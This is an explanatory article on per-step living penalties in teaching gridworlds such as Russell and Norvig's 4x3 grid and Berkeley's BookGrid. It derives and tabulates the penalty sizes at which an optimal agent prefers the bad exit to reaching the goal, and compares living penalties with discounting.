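# Per-step living penalties in teaching gridworlds and the incentive to end episodes early

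## The gridworld and its living penalty

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. The program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Introductory courses often start with a gridworld, a toy environment of squares in which the agent moves one square at a time towards a goal. Many gridworlds attach a small negative reward to every move, called the living penalty (some authors call it a step penalty or a time penalty). Teachers use it to encourage the agent to reach the goal in fewer moves, since each move reduces its total reward.

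The penalty stops when the run ends, whether or not the agent has reached the goal. This causes no trouble if reaching the goal is the only way a run can end. But if there is also a bad ending, a large enough penalty can make it worth more than a long route to the goal, and an agent that chooses the bad ending is then maximising its reward. One small grid can illustrate the definitions needed to work out when this happens.

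### One grid, four columns by three rows

The grid comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It is four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square and exits in two others. DeNero and Klein reproduce it as BookGrid in *gridworld.py* for CS188, the introductory AI course at the University of California, Berkeley.

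BookGrid is an example of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a problem in which an agent makes a sequence of choices and chance affects the results. Abbeel's CS188 lecture slides, *Markov Decision Processes*, define an MDP by its states, its actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a start state and perhaps a terminal state, after which nothing more happens. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In BookGrid, the state is the square the agent occupies. There are eleven open squares, and the agent starts at the bottom left. From nine of them it can try to move north, south, east or west. The other two are exits, one worth +1 in the top right corner and the other worth −1 directly below it.

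A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If a wall or the edge of the grid is in the way, the agent stays put. So an agent that tries to go north from the start ends up one square north with probability 0.8, one square east with probability 0.1, and still at the start with probability 0.1, because a slip to the west runs into the edge.

Because of this noise, a fixed list of moves does not solve the problem. The direct route to the +1 exit is two moves north and three east. Russell and Norvig calculate that an agent issuing those five commands blindly reaches the exit with probability 0.32776, a small part of which comes from accidentally going around the other side of the wall. The agent instead needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state.

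An episode is one run of the task, from a start state to an ending. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Often the sum is discounted. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

In Abbeel's example, with γ = 0.5, the rewards 1, 2, 3 in that order have a return of 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75. In the reverse order, they have a return of 4.25. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards.

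The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy; the optimal value assumes the best policy. Russell and Norvig give these optimal values for their grid, with γ = 1 and a reward of −0.04 in every square except the exits:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 (top) | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.918 | exit, +1 |
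| Row 2 | 0.762 | wall | 0.660 | exit, −1 |
| Row 1 (bottom) | 0.705 (start) | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.388 |

Each square's value depends on the values around it. In the square just left of the +1 exit, the best move is east. Each step gives a reward of −0.04. The agent reaches the exit with probability 0.8, bumps into the top edge and stays with probability 0.1, and slips south with probability 0.1. The square's value is −0.04 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.918 + 0.1 × 0.660 = 0.918, rounded to three decimal places. The Bellman equation expresses this relation between a state's value and the values of the states that can follow it. The value iteration algorithm solves the equation by setting every value to zero and then applying the equation to all the squares repeatedly until the values settle.

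Value iteration is a planning method that needs the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. In UC Berkeley's *Project 3* (2025), the assignment that uses the course code, students first write a value iteration agent and then a Q-learning agent, which works without that information and estimates the value of each action by trial and error. Under a living penalty, a planner with correct values heads for the −1 exit only if that is the best policy under the rewards, while a Q-learning agent may also end up there because it has not yet found anything better.

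### How the code charges for a step

In the code, livingReward sets the reward for every step that does not end the episode. This living reward can be positive, zero or negative. A negative living reward is a living penalty, and c is its size, so a living reward of −0.04 is a living penalty with c = 0.04.

The reward depends only on the square the agent is in when it acts, not on the action it attempts or where it lands. On an ordinary square, the agent receives the living reward for every move, including a move into a wall that leaves it where it was.

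Collecting the reward on an exit square takes two actions. The move onto the square earns only the living reward, like every move before it. The only action available there is "exit", which earns the number written on the square, with no living reward added, and puts the agent in a state off the grid that the code labels TERMINAL_STATE. This state has no actions and a reward of 0.0, and the program ends the episode there. DeNero and Klein note in a comment that the exit squares are "technically non-terminals", and that they chose this arrangement to match the examples in Russell and Norvig's book. The agent can't quit from an ordinary square, so it has to reach an exit before it can leave.

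*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a widely used textbook, treats the end of any episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields only rewards of zero. The return is then the same whether one adds up the rewards to the last step or forever. The future after an ending therefore has a value of zero, which is higher than the total of any further living penalties.

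For an agent that makes n moves and then exits on a square worth x, the undiscounted return is

x − cn

and with discounting, under the course code, it is

γⁿx − c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹).

If the agent takes the direct five-move route to the +1 exit and no move slips, its return is 0.8 with c = 0.04 and no discounting. With the code's default settings of γ = 0.9 and no living penalty, the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Berkeley's instructors warn students about the effect of discounting, since someone who steers the agent by hand to the +1 exit might expect a return of 1.

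Other versions of the grid apply the penalty slightly differently. Russell and Norvig attach the reward to the state rather than to the move, and an agent that reaches the +1 exit after ten steps gets 1 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.6, the same as in the course code without discounting. Hahsler's *MDP*, a version of the example in the programming language R, gives a reward of −0.04 for every move except the last, which gives only +1 or −1. This raises the value of the start square from 0.705 to 0.745, and every other ordinary square also gains 0.04. The best policy does not change, because each finished episode contains exactly one last move. Czech Technical University's *Grid-world ad Russell* instead subtracts one twenty-fifth (0.04) of the length of the sequence from the final reward.

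### A setting that students vary

The default living reward in the course code is 0.0, so anyone who runs BookGrid without changing the options gets no living penalty, and only the discount factor gives the agent a reason to reach the +1 exit quickly. In a comment, DeNero and Klein describe the parameter as the "(negative)" reward for leaving normal states, so they evidently expected people to set it below zero. Abbeel describes it more loosely as a small "living" reward each step that "can be negative", with the big rewards, good or bad, coming at the end. His worked example of value iteration, which runs from zero rounds to a hundred, keeps the living reward at 0. Elsewhere in the same lecture, he shows an optimal policy for −0.03 and then the optimal policies for four different penalties side by side.

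The assignment's second question uses a different layout, DiscountGrid, which has a close exit worth +1, a distant exit worth +10 and a row of squares worth −10 along the bottom. Students choose the discount, the noise and the living reward to produce a specified optimal policy. In four cases, the agent must head for either the close or the distant exit, by either the short path along the dangerous row or the long path away from it. In a fifth case, it must avoid every exit, so that the episode never ends. If no combination of settings produces the required behaviour, the correct answer is that it is impossible.

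A student who works through this exercise has to learn how the three settings trade off against each other, though it is possible to come away with only the habit of penalizing every step. Students outside Berkeley also encounter the exercise. Rutgers University's *Project 3* and Williams College's *Project 3* are both adapted from it, and students in Georgetown University's *COSC-3450* (2026) still write their programs for Russell and Norvig's grid.

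### The usual sizes: −0.04 and −1

Readers who have seen a living penalty in a textbook have probably seen one of two values. One is Russell and Norvig's −0.04, which is small compared with the exit rewards, since it takes 25 steps to cancel the +1. They explain that the penalty gives the agent an incentive to reach the goal quickly, and add that the agent "does not enjoy living in this environment". This is a joke that fits the name "living reward". The program adds up rewards and picks the actions with the highest expected total.

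Sutton and Barto generally use a living penalty of −1 per step. They write that a robot learning to escape from a maze is often given a reward of −1 for every time step before it escapes. Their first gridworld with a living penalty is a four-by-four grid with the terminal state in two opposite corners, a reward of −1 on every move, no extra reward for reaching the terminal state, and no discounting. The value of a square is therefore the negative of the expected number of moves remaining. For nonterminal squares, this is −1, −2 or −3 under the best policy, and between −14 and −22 under a policy that moves at random. Their windy gridworld, where a crosswind pushes the agent upwards in the middle columns, has the same penalty. The shortest route there takes 15 steps, for a return of −15.

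The effect of a living penalty depends on its size relative to the other rewards in the task, so −1 should not be read as 25 times harsher than −0.04. These two grids have no other rewards, so a penalty of 0.04 or 100 per step would lead to the same shortest routes. In Russell and Norvig's grid, where the exits give +1 and −1, the same change would matter a great deal. Some gridworlds have no living penalty. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a five-by-five grid, the agent loses 1 for trying to step off the edge, gains 10 or 5 on leaving two special squares, and gets 0 for any other move.

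Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking grid comes closest to having a bad ending. Each ordinary move there also gives a reward of −1, and stepping into the cliff gives −100. But the cliff does not end the episode. The agent returns to the start, and the penalties continue until it reaches the goal. In all three of their grids with a per-step penalty, then, only reaching the goal stops the penalties, so the agent can end the episode sooner only by completing the task sooner.

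BookGrid is different because the charge stops at the −1 exit as well as the +1 exit. The −1 square is an early exit, meaning that the agent can end the episode there without completing the intended task. The charge therefore gives the agent an incentive to reach either exit.

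## Why designers charge for each step

Designers have good reasons to use a living penalty, even in a grid with a bad exit. Saving time may be the purpose of the task. Even if it isn't, the agent may need a reason to prefer a quick route to a slow one. The penalty can also help the agent find the goal sooner while it is still learning.

### When time is the real cost

If a robot arm has to reach an object as quickly as possible, the designer can give it −1 on every step and end the episode when it gets there. Without discounting, an episode of T steps has a return of −T, so the policy with the highest expected return also has the lowest expected time. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this the minimum-time specification in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. The designer doesn't have to decide how much the goal is worth or give the robot any hints about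 how to reach it.

The mathematics behind it is the stochastic shortest path problem. An ordinary shortest path problem asks for the route through a network with the smallest total length. In the stochastic version, each choice only sets the probabilities of where the traveller goes next, and the aim is the smallest expected total cost. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, trace it to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. If every step costs 1, the expected cost J of a policy that takes action a in state s satisfies

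J(s) = 1 + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′), with J(goal) = 0,

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards, and J(s) is the expected number of steps left.

The theory assumes that the destination is absorbing and cost-free. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability one from every state. At least one proper policy must exist, and every improper policy must have infinite expected cost from at least one state. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) still uses these assumptions. When each state has finitely many actions, they guarantee that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, that value iteration finds it from any starting values, and that some optimal policy is proper. A fixed charge on every step satisfies the condition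 on improper policies, because any chance of never arriving makes the expected cost infinite.

In a minimum-time task, the episode ends only at the goal, so any policy certain to end the episode is certain to finish the task. BookGrid fits the same mathematics if we assign the exit rewards to the last step, since both exits lead to the same terminal state. But a proper policy is then one that is certain to reach either exit, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will reach the good one.

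The effect of a step penalty also depends on whether a hazard ends the episode. In *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, Koenig and Liu (2002) study planning around traps, such as a staircase that an indoor robot might fall down. They show that under an undiscounted step penalty, the plan with the highest expected reward is certain to reach the goal if any plan is. A trapped robot receives penalties forever, so even a small chance of falling in makes the expected return minus infinity. If the fall ended the episode, the penalties would stop and the guarantee would no longer hold.

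Vasan and colleagues avoid this problem by continuing the same episode when the arm runs out of time. They move the arm to a new starting position, leave the target where it was, and penalize the time the reset takes. In their example, the limit is 100 steps and each reset adds a penalty of 20. An agent that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385, so it doesn't benefit from timing out.

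### Telling a short route from a long one

A designer may want the agent to avoid unnecessary moves even when speed is a secondary concern. Suppose BookGrid had no living penalty and no discounting. If no move slips, the agent gets a return of 1 whether it reaches the +1 exit in five moves or fifteen. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) points out that Q-learning cannot distinguish paths of different lengths under a reward like this. With a living penalty of 0.04 per move, the return is 0.80 for the five-move path and 0.40 for the fifteen-move path.

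When the only reward is for reaching the goal and there is no discounting, the agent's expected return is proportional to its probability of getting there. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) uses this to find the policy most likely to reach the goal, assigning a cost of −1 to the step that arrives and zero to all others. This is useful when failure matters much more than delay, but the time taken then has no effect on which policy is chosen. The theory above can also stop applying. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis note that when every step before stopping has zero cost, a policy that never stops no longer has infinite cost, and their results fail.

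A penalty of 0.001 per step is enough to break the tie. It gives the five-move route a return of 0.995 and the fifteen-move route 0.985, so a planner can choose the shorter one. Tie-breaking therefore justifies a much smaller penalty than a designer might set if time really mattered.

### Why zero is an optimistic starting point

The argument about learning speed goes back to the 1990s. Koenig and Simmons's *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* shows that a simple change in the rewards, or in the values the agent starts with, can make an impractically slow search manageable.

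Koenig's thesis compares two ways of rewarding a Q-learning agent. In the goal-reward representation, the action that reaches the goal earns +1 and every other action earns 0. In the action-penalty representation, every action earns −1, including the one that reaches the goal. The agent starts with all its value estimates at zero. It always takes the action with the highest estimate, choosing at random among ties, and its actions have deterministic outcomes. Koenig counts the actions the agent takes to reach the goal for the first time.

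With the goal reward, the agent's estimates start at zero and stay there until it first reaches the goal, because every reward before then is zero. The agent therefore has no record of what it has tried, and it wanders at random. In some environments, the number of actions it needs to reach the goal this way grows exponentially with the number of states. For example, the goal might be 20 steps down a corridor where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent would need 20 correct choices in a row, which takes about 2.1 million random actions on average.

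With the step penalty, the agent's value estimate for the first action it tries in a state drops from 0 to −1. The estimates for the untried actions are still 0, so the agent tries one of them the next time it is in that state. Zero is optimistic because no action is worth more than −1, since even the action that reaches the goal earns a reward of −1. Each estimate starts too high and falls when the agent tries the action, so the agent favours the actions it has tried least. Koenig proves that the number of actions before the agent first reaches the goal then grows no faster than the cube of the number of states.

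A designer can get the better exploration without a step penalty, though. Koenig gets the same cubic bound with a discounted goal reward by starting the estimates at one instead of zero. No action can earn more than one under that reward, so these estimates are optimistic too.

The proofs also do not cover stochastic environments such as BookGrid, where moves can slip. A run of bad luck there can push the estimate for a good action below its true value, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never try the good one again.

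### Tests of learning speed

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) compared three rewards on a chain of 60 states, with a discount factor of 0.95. The agent starts at the left end and the goal is at the right end. The rewards were +1 at the goal, −1 per step, and both together. One of their measures was the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A small gap makes the best action harder to identify when the value estimates contain errors. The gap was 0.0024 with the goal reward, 0.0485 with the step penalty and 0.0509 with both. Q-learning was also faster with either reward that included the penalty, and they advise designers to penalize steps.

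Much of the difference in the gap is a matter of scale. At a discount factor of 0.95, n penalties of −1 add up to

−(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −20 + 20γⁿ.

The −20 is the same for every route, so the penalty ranks routes exactly as a goal reward of 20 would, which explains why the gap is about 20 times as large. But with a goal reward of 20, an agent whose value estimates start at zero would still wander until it first found the goal, so the penalty keeps the exploration advantage that Koenig described.

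Sowerby and colleagues also worked on Russell and Norvig's grid. They generated about ten million random reward functions and found that only about 5,000, or 0.05%, made the intended policy optimal. They then used an optimization program to choose the rewards, which gave −0.0223 per step, +0.6119 at the goal and −1 at the bad exit. Over 100,000 steps, Q-learning ranked the correct action first 88,364 times with these rewards and 83,666 times with the textbook's −0.04, +1 and −1. The rewards that led to faster learning therefore had a smaller step penalty relative to the bad exit. The program was also limited to rewards that kept the intended policy optimal, a check that a designer picking a penalty by hand may well skip.

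The robot experiments by Vasan and colleagues give a more mixed picture. In simulation, a two-jointed arm had to move its fingertip to a target under one of three schemes:

| Scheme | Reward | When the episode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | Minus the distance to the target, or +1 inside it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | +1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 per step | When the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops |

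Thirty agents learned under each scheme, with the same algorithm and settings. The minimum-time agents learned the most slowly and the least steadily. But once trained, they reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and about twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed on it longer. On the hard version, they also scored higher on the guiding reward than the agents trained on it. Besides the penalty, the schemes differed in that only the minimum-time agents had to come almost to rest to end an episode, which may partly explain why they stayed on the target longer.

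Vasan and colleagues then trained four real robots from camera images using only a reward of −1 per step, and the robots learned their tasks within two to three hours. To learn, the robots had to reach the goal by accident often enough at the start, because a constant −1 doesn't show which way to go. The researchers aimed for at least ten accidental hits in 20,000 steps and adjusted the time limit to get them. One arm averaged about 13 hits with a limit of three or six seconds, but only about 8 with a limit of thirty seconds.

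The most recent comparison uses MountainCar, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) made the valley deeper and tested whether returning the car to its starting point at random moments would speed up learning. They ran 2,048 agents at each reset rate, using a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network. With a reward of +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, moderate resetting helped because the car found the goal more often. With a reward of −1 per step, resetting made little difference, and the highest rates did some harm.

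Zhou and colleagues conclude that exploration was no longer the main bottleneck under the step penalty. This agrees with Koenig's explanation, but the evidence is indirect. They tuned the learning rate and the exploration schedule separately for each reward, and they compared reset rates, so their experiment doesn't measure how much faster one reward is than the other.

The tests support using a step penalty rather than a goal reward alone when the estimates start at zero. In the arm experiment, however, the step penalty was the slowest of the three.

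### How discounting differs

Discounting and a living penalty can both make an agent hurry, and they produce the same shortest routes when there is only one ending and the environment has no randomness. When an ending is bad, discounting raises the return for reaching it later, whereas a living penalty lowers it. The table gives the return for leaving BookGrid by each exit after a given number of moves, first with a discount factor of 0.9 and no living penalty, then with a living penalty of 0.04 and no discounting.

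| Moves before exit | +1 exit, discounting | −1 exit, discounting | +1 exit, penalty | −1 exit, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.96 | −1.04 |
| 5 | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0.80 | −1.20 |
| 20 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.20 | −1.80 |

Under discounting, the −1 exit becomes less bad the longer the agent puts it off, and an agent that never leaves gets 0, whereas under the penalty, waiting makes both exits worse. Koenig mentions a common interpretation of discounting in which the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of dying after every action and collecting nothing more. Such an agent should reach a good exit before it dies and put off a bad one because it may die first.

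Step penalties and discounting also treat risk differently. Suppose one route to the goal always takes 10 steps, and another takes either 1 step or 21, with equal probability. The second averages 11 steps, so an undiscounted step penalty favours the first. With a goal reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the first route is worth 0.35 and the second 0.50, so discounting favours the second. Koenig shows that discounting a goal reward amounts to preferring this kind of gamble.

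If rewards are discounted, an agent can still prefer a short, risky route to a long, safe one even when each step carries a penalty. With a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a trap forever gives a return of only −10. A safe 20-step route then has a return of −8.8, while a two-step route with a 50% chance of ending in the trap has an expected return of −5.95. This is why Koenig and Liu's guarantee requires an undiscounted penalty.

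Discounting can also make an agent take longer. Zhou and colleagues built a windy version of the cliff-walking grid with no living penalty. The agent gets +10 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling, which returns it to the start. Lower discount factors produced longer routes, further from the cliff. At a discount factor of 0.5, a goal 20 steps away is worth about 0.00001, so the agent gains almost nothing by hurrying, while a fall on the next step still counts for nearly the full −100.

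Many designers use discounting and a living penalty together. For an agent that makes n moves and then takes an exit worth x, the return can be rearranged as

γⁿ(x + c/(1 − γ)) − c/(1 − γ).

The last term is the same in every episode, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. In effect, the penalty adds c/(1 − γ) to the reward for every ending, good or bad. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.04, the agent behaves as if there were no penalty and BookGrid's exits were worth 1.4 and −0.6. It still has a reason to avoid the bad exit, but a weaker one. A penalty of 0.2 raises those values to 3 and 1, so the agent would rather take the bad exit than stay on the grid forever.

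## When an early exit is worth more than finishing

An agent that prefers the bad exit to staying on the grid forever may still do better by finishing. It should quit only if the living penalties it avoids add up to more than the reward it gives up. The break-even penalty is the living penalty at which quitting and finishing have the same expected return. Without noise or discounting, it can be calculated with one line of algebra.

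### The break-even penalty

Suppose finishing takes n moves and earns a final reward of G. An early exit takes m moves and earns X, which is less than G. Each move costs c, so finishing has a return of G − cn and quitting has a return of X − cm. Quitting is better when X − cm > G − cn, or

c > (G − X)/(n − m), for n > m.

The top of the fraction is the reward the agent loses by quitting, and the bottom is the number of moves saved. If the early exit is no closer than the goal, quitting saves no moves, so no living penalty can make it the better choice.

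As before, it makes no difference whether the last move carries a charge, since finishing and quitting each include exactly one.

### BookGrid without noise

In BookGrid, the two exits have rewards of +1 and −1, so an agent that quits by taking the −1 exit gives up 2. If moves never slip, an agent directly below the −1 exit is one move from it and four moves from the +1 exit (west, north, north, east). Quitting therefore saves three moves, and the break-even penalty is 2/3 per move. With a penalty of 0.7, finishing has a return of −1.8 and quitting has a return of −1.7.

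From the start square, the +1 exit is five moves away and the −1 exit is four. Taking the −1 exit saves one move but gives up 2 points of reward, so the two exits break even at a penalty of 2 per move. From another square, the agent takes the −1 exit at a third of that penalty, which a designer who checks only the start square would miss.

The textbook's living reward of −0.04 is far from both thresholds. Svoboda and Pošík (2024), in *Sequential decisions under uncertainty*, give the noise-free values of the squares at this reward. The square below the −1 exit has a value of 0.84, whereas taking that exit from it would return −1.04.

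An agent should exit early when the total penalty for the extra moves to the better exit is greater than the difference between the two exits' rewards. The notebook that accompanies *Making Complex Decisions* instead compares a single step with an exit, explaining that with a living reward of −4 the agent heads for the nearest exit because a step is now worse than the worst exit. That comparison gives wrong answers in both directions. A penalty of 0.7 is smaller than the loss of 1 at the bad exit but is enough to make the agent quit from the square below it. An agent at the start should still finish when the penalty is 1.5, which is larger than that loss.

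The threshold also scales with the rewards. An exercise at Calvin University uses the same grid as BookGrid, but with a living reward of −3 and exits of +100 and −100. With BookGrid's exits of +1 and −1, a penalty of 3 would make an agent head for the bad exit from the start square. With the exercise's larger exits, it has the same effect as a penalty of 0.03 in BookGrid, and the break-even penalty for the square below the bad exit is about 67.

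### What noise changes

When moves can slip, the formula still works if G and X are the expected final rewards of the two policies and n and m are their expected numbers of moves.

Take the square below the −1 exit again, with BookGrid's usual 80% chance of moving as intended. An agent that tries to finish makes 4.51 moves on average, and it falls into the −1 exit in about 23% of episodes. Its expected final reward is therefore 0.537 instead of 1. An agent that heads for the −1 exit makes 1.50 moves on average and occasionally ends up at the +1 exit by accident, for an expected final reward of −0.825. The break-even penalty is

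(0.537 + 0.825)/(4.51 − 1.50) = 0.453.

Quitting still saves about three moves, but the agent gives up less by doing it, because trying to finish often ends badly anyway. Solving the Bellman equation for the whole grid gives the thresholds for all five squares that are closer to the −1 exit than to the +1 exit:

| Square | Moves to −1 | Moves to +1 | Break-even penalty without noise | Break-even penalty with noise |
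|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the −1 exit | 1 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.453 |
| Third in the bottom row | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.564 |
| Second in the bottom row | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.564 |
| Start | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1.564 |
| Left of the −1 exit | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.650 |

Noise lowers every threshold. Three squares share a threshold of 1.564 because, at penalties this high, an agent leaving the start goes east along the bottom row, and its route to either exit depends on what it does at the third square.

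A tiny change in the penalty can have a large effect at these points. An agent from the start ends at the −1 exit in about 19% of episodes when the penalty is just below 1.564, and in about 79% when it is just above. In the 19%, the agent slips either into the exit or into the square below it, where the penalty is already high enough to make it quit. *Q-Learning on a Gridworld from Absolute Zero*, a guide to a Stanford homework exercise, gives a similar example on a five-by-four grid with two goals at different distances, where a small change in the step reward flips the optimal policy.

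### Four penalties, four policies

Abbeel's slide shows the optimal policies for living rewards of −0.01, −0.03, −0.4 and −2.0. Without discounting, four of the nine ordinary squares have the same best action for all four rewards. It is east along the top row and north from the square above the start. The table gives the best action in the other five squares and the results for an agent that begins at the start square.

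| Living reward | Start | Second in bottom row | Third in bottom row | Below −1 | Left of −1 | Episodes ending at −1 | Average moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | north | west | west | south | west | 0% | 7.7 |
| −0.03 | north | west | west | west | north | 1.4% | 6.7 |
| −0.4 | north | east | north | west | north | 2.7% | 6.4 |
| −2.0 | east | east | east | north | east | 89% | 5.0 |

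With a penalty of only −0.01 per step, the agent will take extra moves to avoid any risk of entering the −1 exit. In the square left of that exit, it pushes west into the wall until a slip carries it north or south, which takes five moves on average. In the square below the exit, it pushes south into the edge of the grid until it slips west, which takes ten moves on average. Svoboda and Pošík describe this as the agent banging its head against the wall.

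At −0.03, the penalty for that much waiting outweighs the risk it removes, so the agent leaves both squares directly. It still takes the long way round from the bottom row, going back west past the start. At −0.4, it takes the shorter route north from the third square, which passes beside the −1 exit. It accepts a higher risk of slipping into that exit to save moves, but never aims for it.

At −2.0 per step, the agent now heads for the −1 exit from all five squares, and from the start it ends there in 89% of episodes. Without noise, −2.0 would be the break-even point for the start square, with a return of −9 for either exit, so noise makes the early exit the better choice. From the top row, the agent still heads for the +1 exit, but only because that exit is closer.

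These policies show two separate effects of a living penalty. Up to −0.4, a larger penalty makes the agent hurry and take more risks on its way to the goal. Beyond the break-even point, it changes which exit the agent heads for. A designer who sees more episodes ending at −1 can't tell from the count alone which effect is responsible.

### Why printed thresholds disagree

Russell and Norvig give ranges of living rewards that differ between editions. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) uses the ranges from the third edition. The last column below gives the limits from solving the Bellman equation without discounting.

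| What the agent does | Third edition | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the nearest exit, even at −1 | Below −1.6284 | Below −1.6497 |
| Takes the shortest route to +1 and accepts the risk of −1 | −0.4278 to −0.0850 | −0.4526 to −0.0850 |
| Takes no risk of reaching −1 | −0.0221 to 0 | −0.0221 to 0 |

Other policies are optimal in the gaps between the ranges. As the penalty grows from zero, the best action in some square changes eight times, at penalties of 0.0221, 0.0274, 0.0448, 0.0850, 0.4526, 0.7311, 1.5643 and 1.6497. The familiar −0.04 falls just short of the third change. At −0.05, an agent in the third square of the bottom row would take the short route past the bad exit instead of the safer, longer route.

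Smith, in *Expectimax and Utilities*, puts the limits at −1.65 and −0.03. The −1.65 matches the recalculated value. Unlike the third edition, Smith doesn't apply the living penalty to the last move, but that can't explain the different limits. The −0.03 is −0.0274 rounded, the penalty at which the agent left of the −1 exit stops pushing against the wall. The third edition's −0.0221 is the penalty at which the agent below that exit stops pushing against the edge.

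The sources also differ on what the agent should do in the square left of the −1 exit. For living rewards below −1.6284, Gao has it go towards the +1 exit, arguing that this is better on average. The notebook for *Making Complex Decisions* has it step into the −1 exit at a living reward of −4. Gao's policy is optimal for penalties between 1.564 and 1.650, and the notebook's is optimal above 1.650.

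The discount factor also matters. The notebook uses γ = 0.9 and prints the same arrows for −0.04 as for −0.4. At −0.04, its arrow in the third square of the bottom row points north, along the risky route. According to the commentary, the agent takes the long way round from that square, which is true of the textbook's undiscounted grid but not of the notebook's printed policy.

Anyone who needs a threshold for a particular grid should therefore recalculate it. Hahsler and *Steward Russell's 4x3 Maze MDP* provide complete versions of the 4x3 grid, and a reader can change the living reward in either one by editing a single number.

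The textbook's algorithm stops when the largest change in any value falls below ε(1 − γ)/γ, where ε is the error the user will accept. With γ = 1, this limit is zero, and no change can be smaller than zero, so the program would run forever. Hahsler's version also stops when the change equals the limit, and it finishes after 58 rounds with a per-step reward of −0.04.

### When the agent may fail

In many tasks, the agent can try to finish and fail. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and earns G, and otherwise ends with a reward of F. If an attempt takes N moves on average, quitting is better when

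c > (pG + (1 − p)F − X)/(N − m), for N > m.

If failing earns the same as quitting (F = X), the condition becomes c > p(G − X)/(N − m). If the average attempt length stays the same, halving the chance of success halves the break-even penalty.

Failure can also be worse than quitting. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −10 and an early exit earns −1. An agent with an 80% chance of success has an expected final reward of −1.2 if it continues, so it should quit even without a living penalty.

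The break-even penalties above assume that the agent knows the best way to finish, but its chance of success also depends on the policy it follows. Hahsler picked one action at random for each square and ran that policy from the start 1,000 times, stopping each run after 100 moves. Every run scored −4, because the agent never reached an exit and lost 0.04 on each move. Going straight to the −1 exit without slipping would have scored −1.12. So at a penalty of 0.04, taking the −1 exit is better than following this random policy, although it is much worse than following the best one.

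### What lowers the threshold

An example task shows how much each part of the formula matters. Finishing takes 20 moves and earns 1, while exiting early takes 5 moves and earns −1. Success is certain at first. In the rows with a 50% chance of success, a failed attempt earns the same as exiting early, and the average attempt length stays the same.

| Change to the task | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|
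| None | 0.133 |
| The early exit is 1 move away instead of 5 | 0.105 |
| The early exit earns −0.2 instead of −1 | 0.080 |
| The chance of success is 50% | 0.067 |
| Finishing takes 40 moves instead of 20 | 0.057 |
| All four changes together | 0.015 |

No single change lowers the threshold to the textbook's 0.04, but together the changes lower it well below that. A designer who copies the 0.04 penalty into the harder task would therefore give the agent an incentive to quit early, even though the same penalty created no such incentive in the original task.

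### A small penalty on a long task

A long enough task can make quitting worth more than finishing, even if the penalty stays at 0.04. Suppose the exits are still worth +1 and −1 and the agent is one move from the bad exit. Quitting returns −1.04, and reaching the good exit in n moves returns 1 − 0.04n, so the two are equal when the good exit is 51 moves away. At 60 moves, finishing returns −1.4 and the agent should quit. In BookGrid, the penalty would have to be about 17 times larger to make the agent quit from one move away.

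Noise in the agent's moves shortens the distance worth travelling to reach the good exit. Suppose the agent is in a corridor one square wide, with an exit at each end. A sideways slip leaves it where it was, so advancing one square takes 1.25 moves on average, and the break-even distance to the good exit falls from 51 squares to 41.

A risk on every move has a stronger effect. Suppose the goal is 50 moves away and each move towards it has a 2% chance of ending the episode with a reward of −1. The agent then succeeds 36% of the time. The break-even penalty falls from 0.041 to 0.024, so a penalty of 0.04, which was just safe without the risk, is clearly too large. A longer route here lowers the chance of success as well as adding penalties.

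Even with a smaller penalty, quitting is worth more than finishing if finishing takes long enough. With c = 0.001 and the same exits, the agent should quit if doing so saves more than 2,000 moves. Only an enormous gridworld would require that many, but a robot making 50 decisions a second takes 2,000 steps in 40 seconds. If its designer raises the rate to 500 decisions a second and leaves the penalty per step alone, the threshold falls to 4 seconds, although the physical task hasn't changed.

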